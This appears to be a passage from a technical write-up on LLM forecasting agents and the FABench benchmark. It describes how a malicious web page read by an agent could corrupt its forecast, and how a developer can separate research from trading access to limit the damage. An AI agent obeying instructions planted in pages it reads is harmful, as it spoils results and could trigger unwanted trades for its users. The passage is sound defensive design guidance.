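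The possible harm also depends on what else the agent can do. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* warns that broad tool permissions can turn a forecasting error into an unnecessary order or alert. FABench agents can only search, read and answer, so a malicious page could spoil a forecast but not make them place a trade. A developer whose agent does trade can run the research in a process without access to the trading account and pass on only the probability and its sources.
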